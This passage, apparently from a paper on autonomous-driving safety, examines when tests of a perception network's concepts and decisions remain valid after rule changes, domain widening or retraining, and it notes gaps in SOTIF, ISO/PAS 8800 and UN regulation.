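for every tested combination g of true concepts. The new rule is safe from perception errors in the same scenes only if β′(α(g)) = β′(g). This is sure to follow from the old tests only when the new action depends on nothing except the old action. A rule that adds "switch on the hazard lights whenever the car stops" meets this condition, because every confusion that left the old decision right leaves the new one right too.

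The ambulance's emergency rule does not meet this requirement. A developer can find what to review by listing the pairs of scenes that the old rule treated alike and the new rule separates. For the ambulance, these are a lone red light paired with each of the two scenes that contain a pedestrian. Even if the network has not changed, the safety case now lacks evidence about whether the network confuses the scenes in these pairs.

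Widening the operational design domain leaves the rule unchanged but adds scenes in which neither the decisions nor the concepts have been tested. If the old domain had no streets where people cross at a red light, nine of the 36 concept maps counted earlier would let the car continue without stopping on such streets. The table shows which evidence a developer can keep after each kind of change.

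| Change | Tests of decisions | Tests of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| New action depends only on the old action | still valid | still valid |
| New rule separates scenes that the old rule treated alike | not enough | still valid for the tested scenes |
| Wider operational design domain | valid only for the old scenes | valid only for the old scenes |
| Retrained network | no longer valid | no longer valid |

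Existing test evidence remains valid only for the concepts that the tests covered. If the new rule uses a concept that the old one did not, such as "school bus signals active", the developer needs new evidence for that concept, even if the network has always output it.

SOTIF comes closest to requiring such a review. ISO defines a functional modification as a change to the functional specification, so a new stop rule counts as one. As Borg and colleagues describe the SOTIF process, a modification leads to updated requirements, and the risk analysis starts from those requirements. A careful analyst would then ask whether a known confusion between red lights and pedestrians had become dangerous. But an analyst who had only the old stopping tests would not know about the confusion.

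ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument and another on retraining, revalidation and renewed approval. The headings alone do not show whether a changed rule triggers a review when the network is unchanged. The UN technical regulation requires monitoring after deployment, which may catch an exposed error, but only after a car has encountered the scene in traffic. None of the public texts from ISO, UL or the UN explicitly requires developers to review evidence on concepts when only the rule has changed.

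Developers' statements are no more specific. General Motors plans to use one system for both driver assistance and driverless cars. That would call for this kind of review, but the company's public account of the design does not describe one. Borg and colleagues say others could use SMIRK as a starting point for work on extending an operational design domain and reusing safety evidence.
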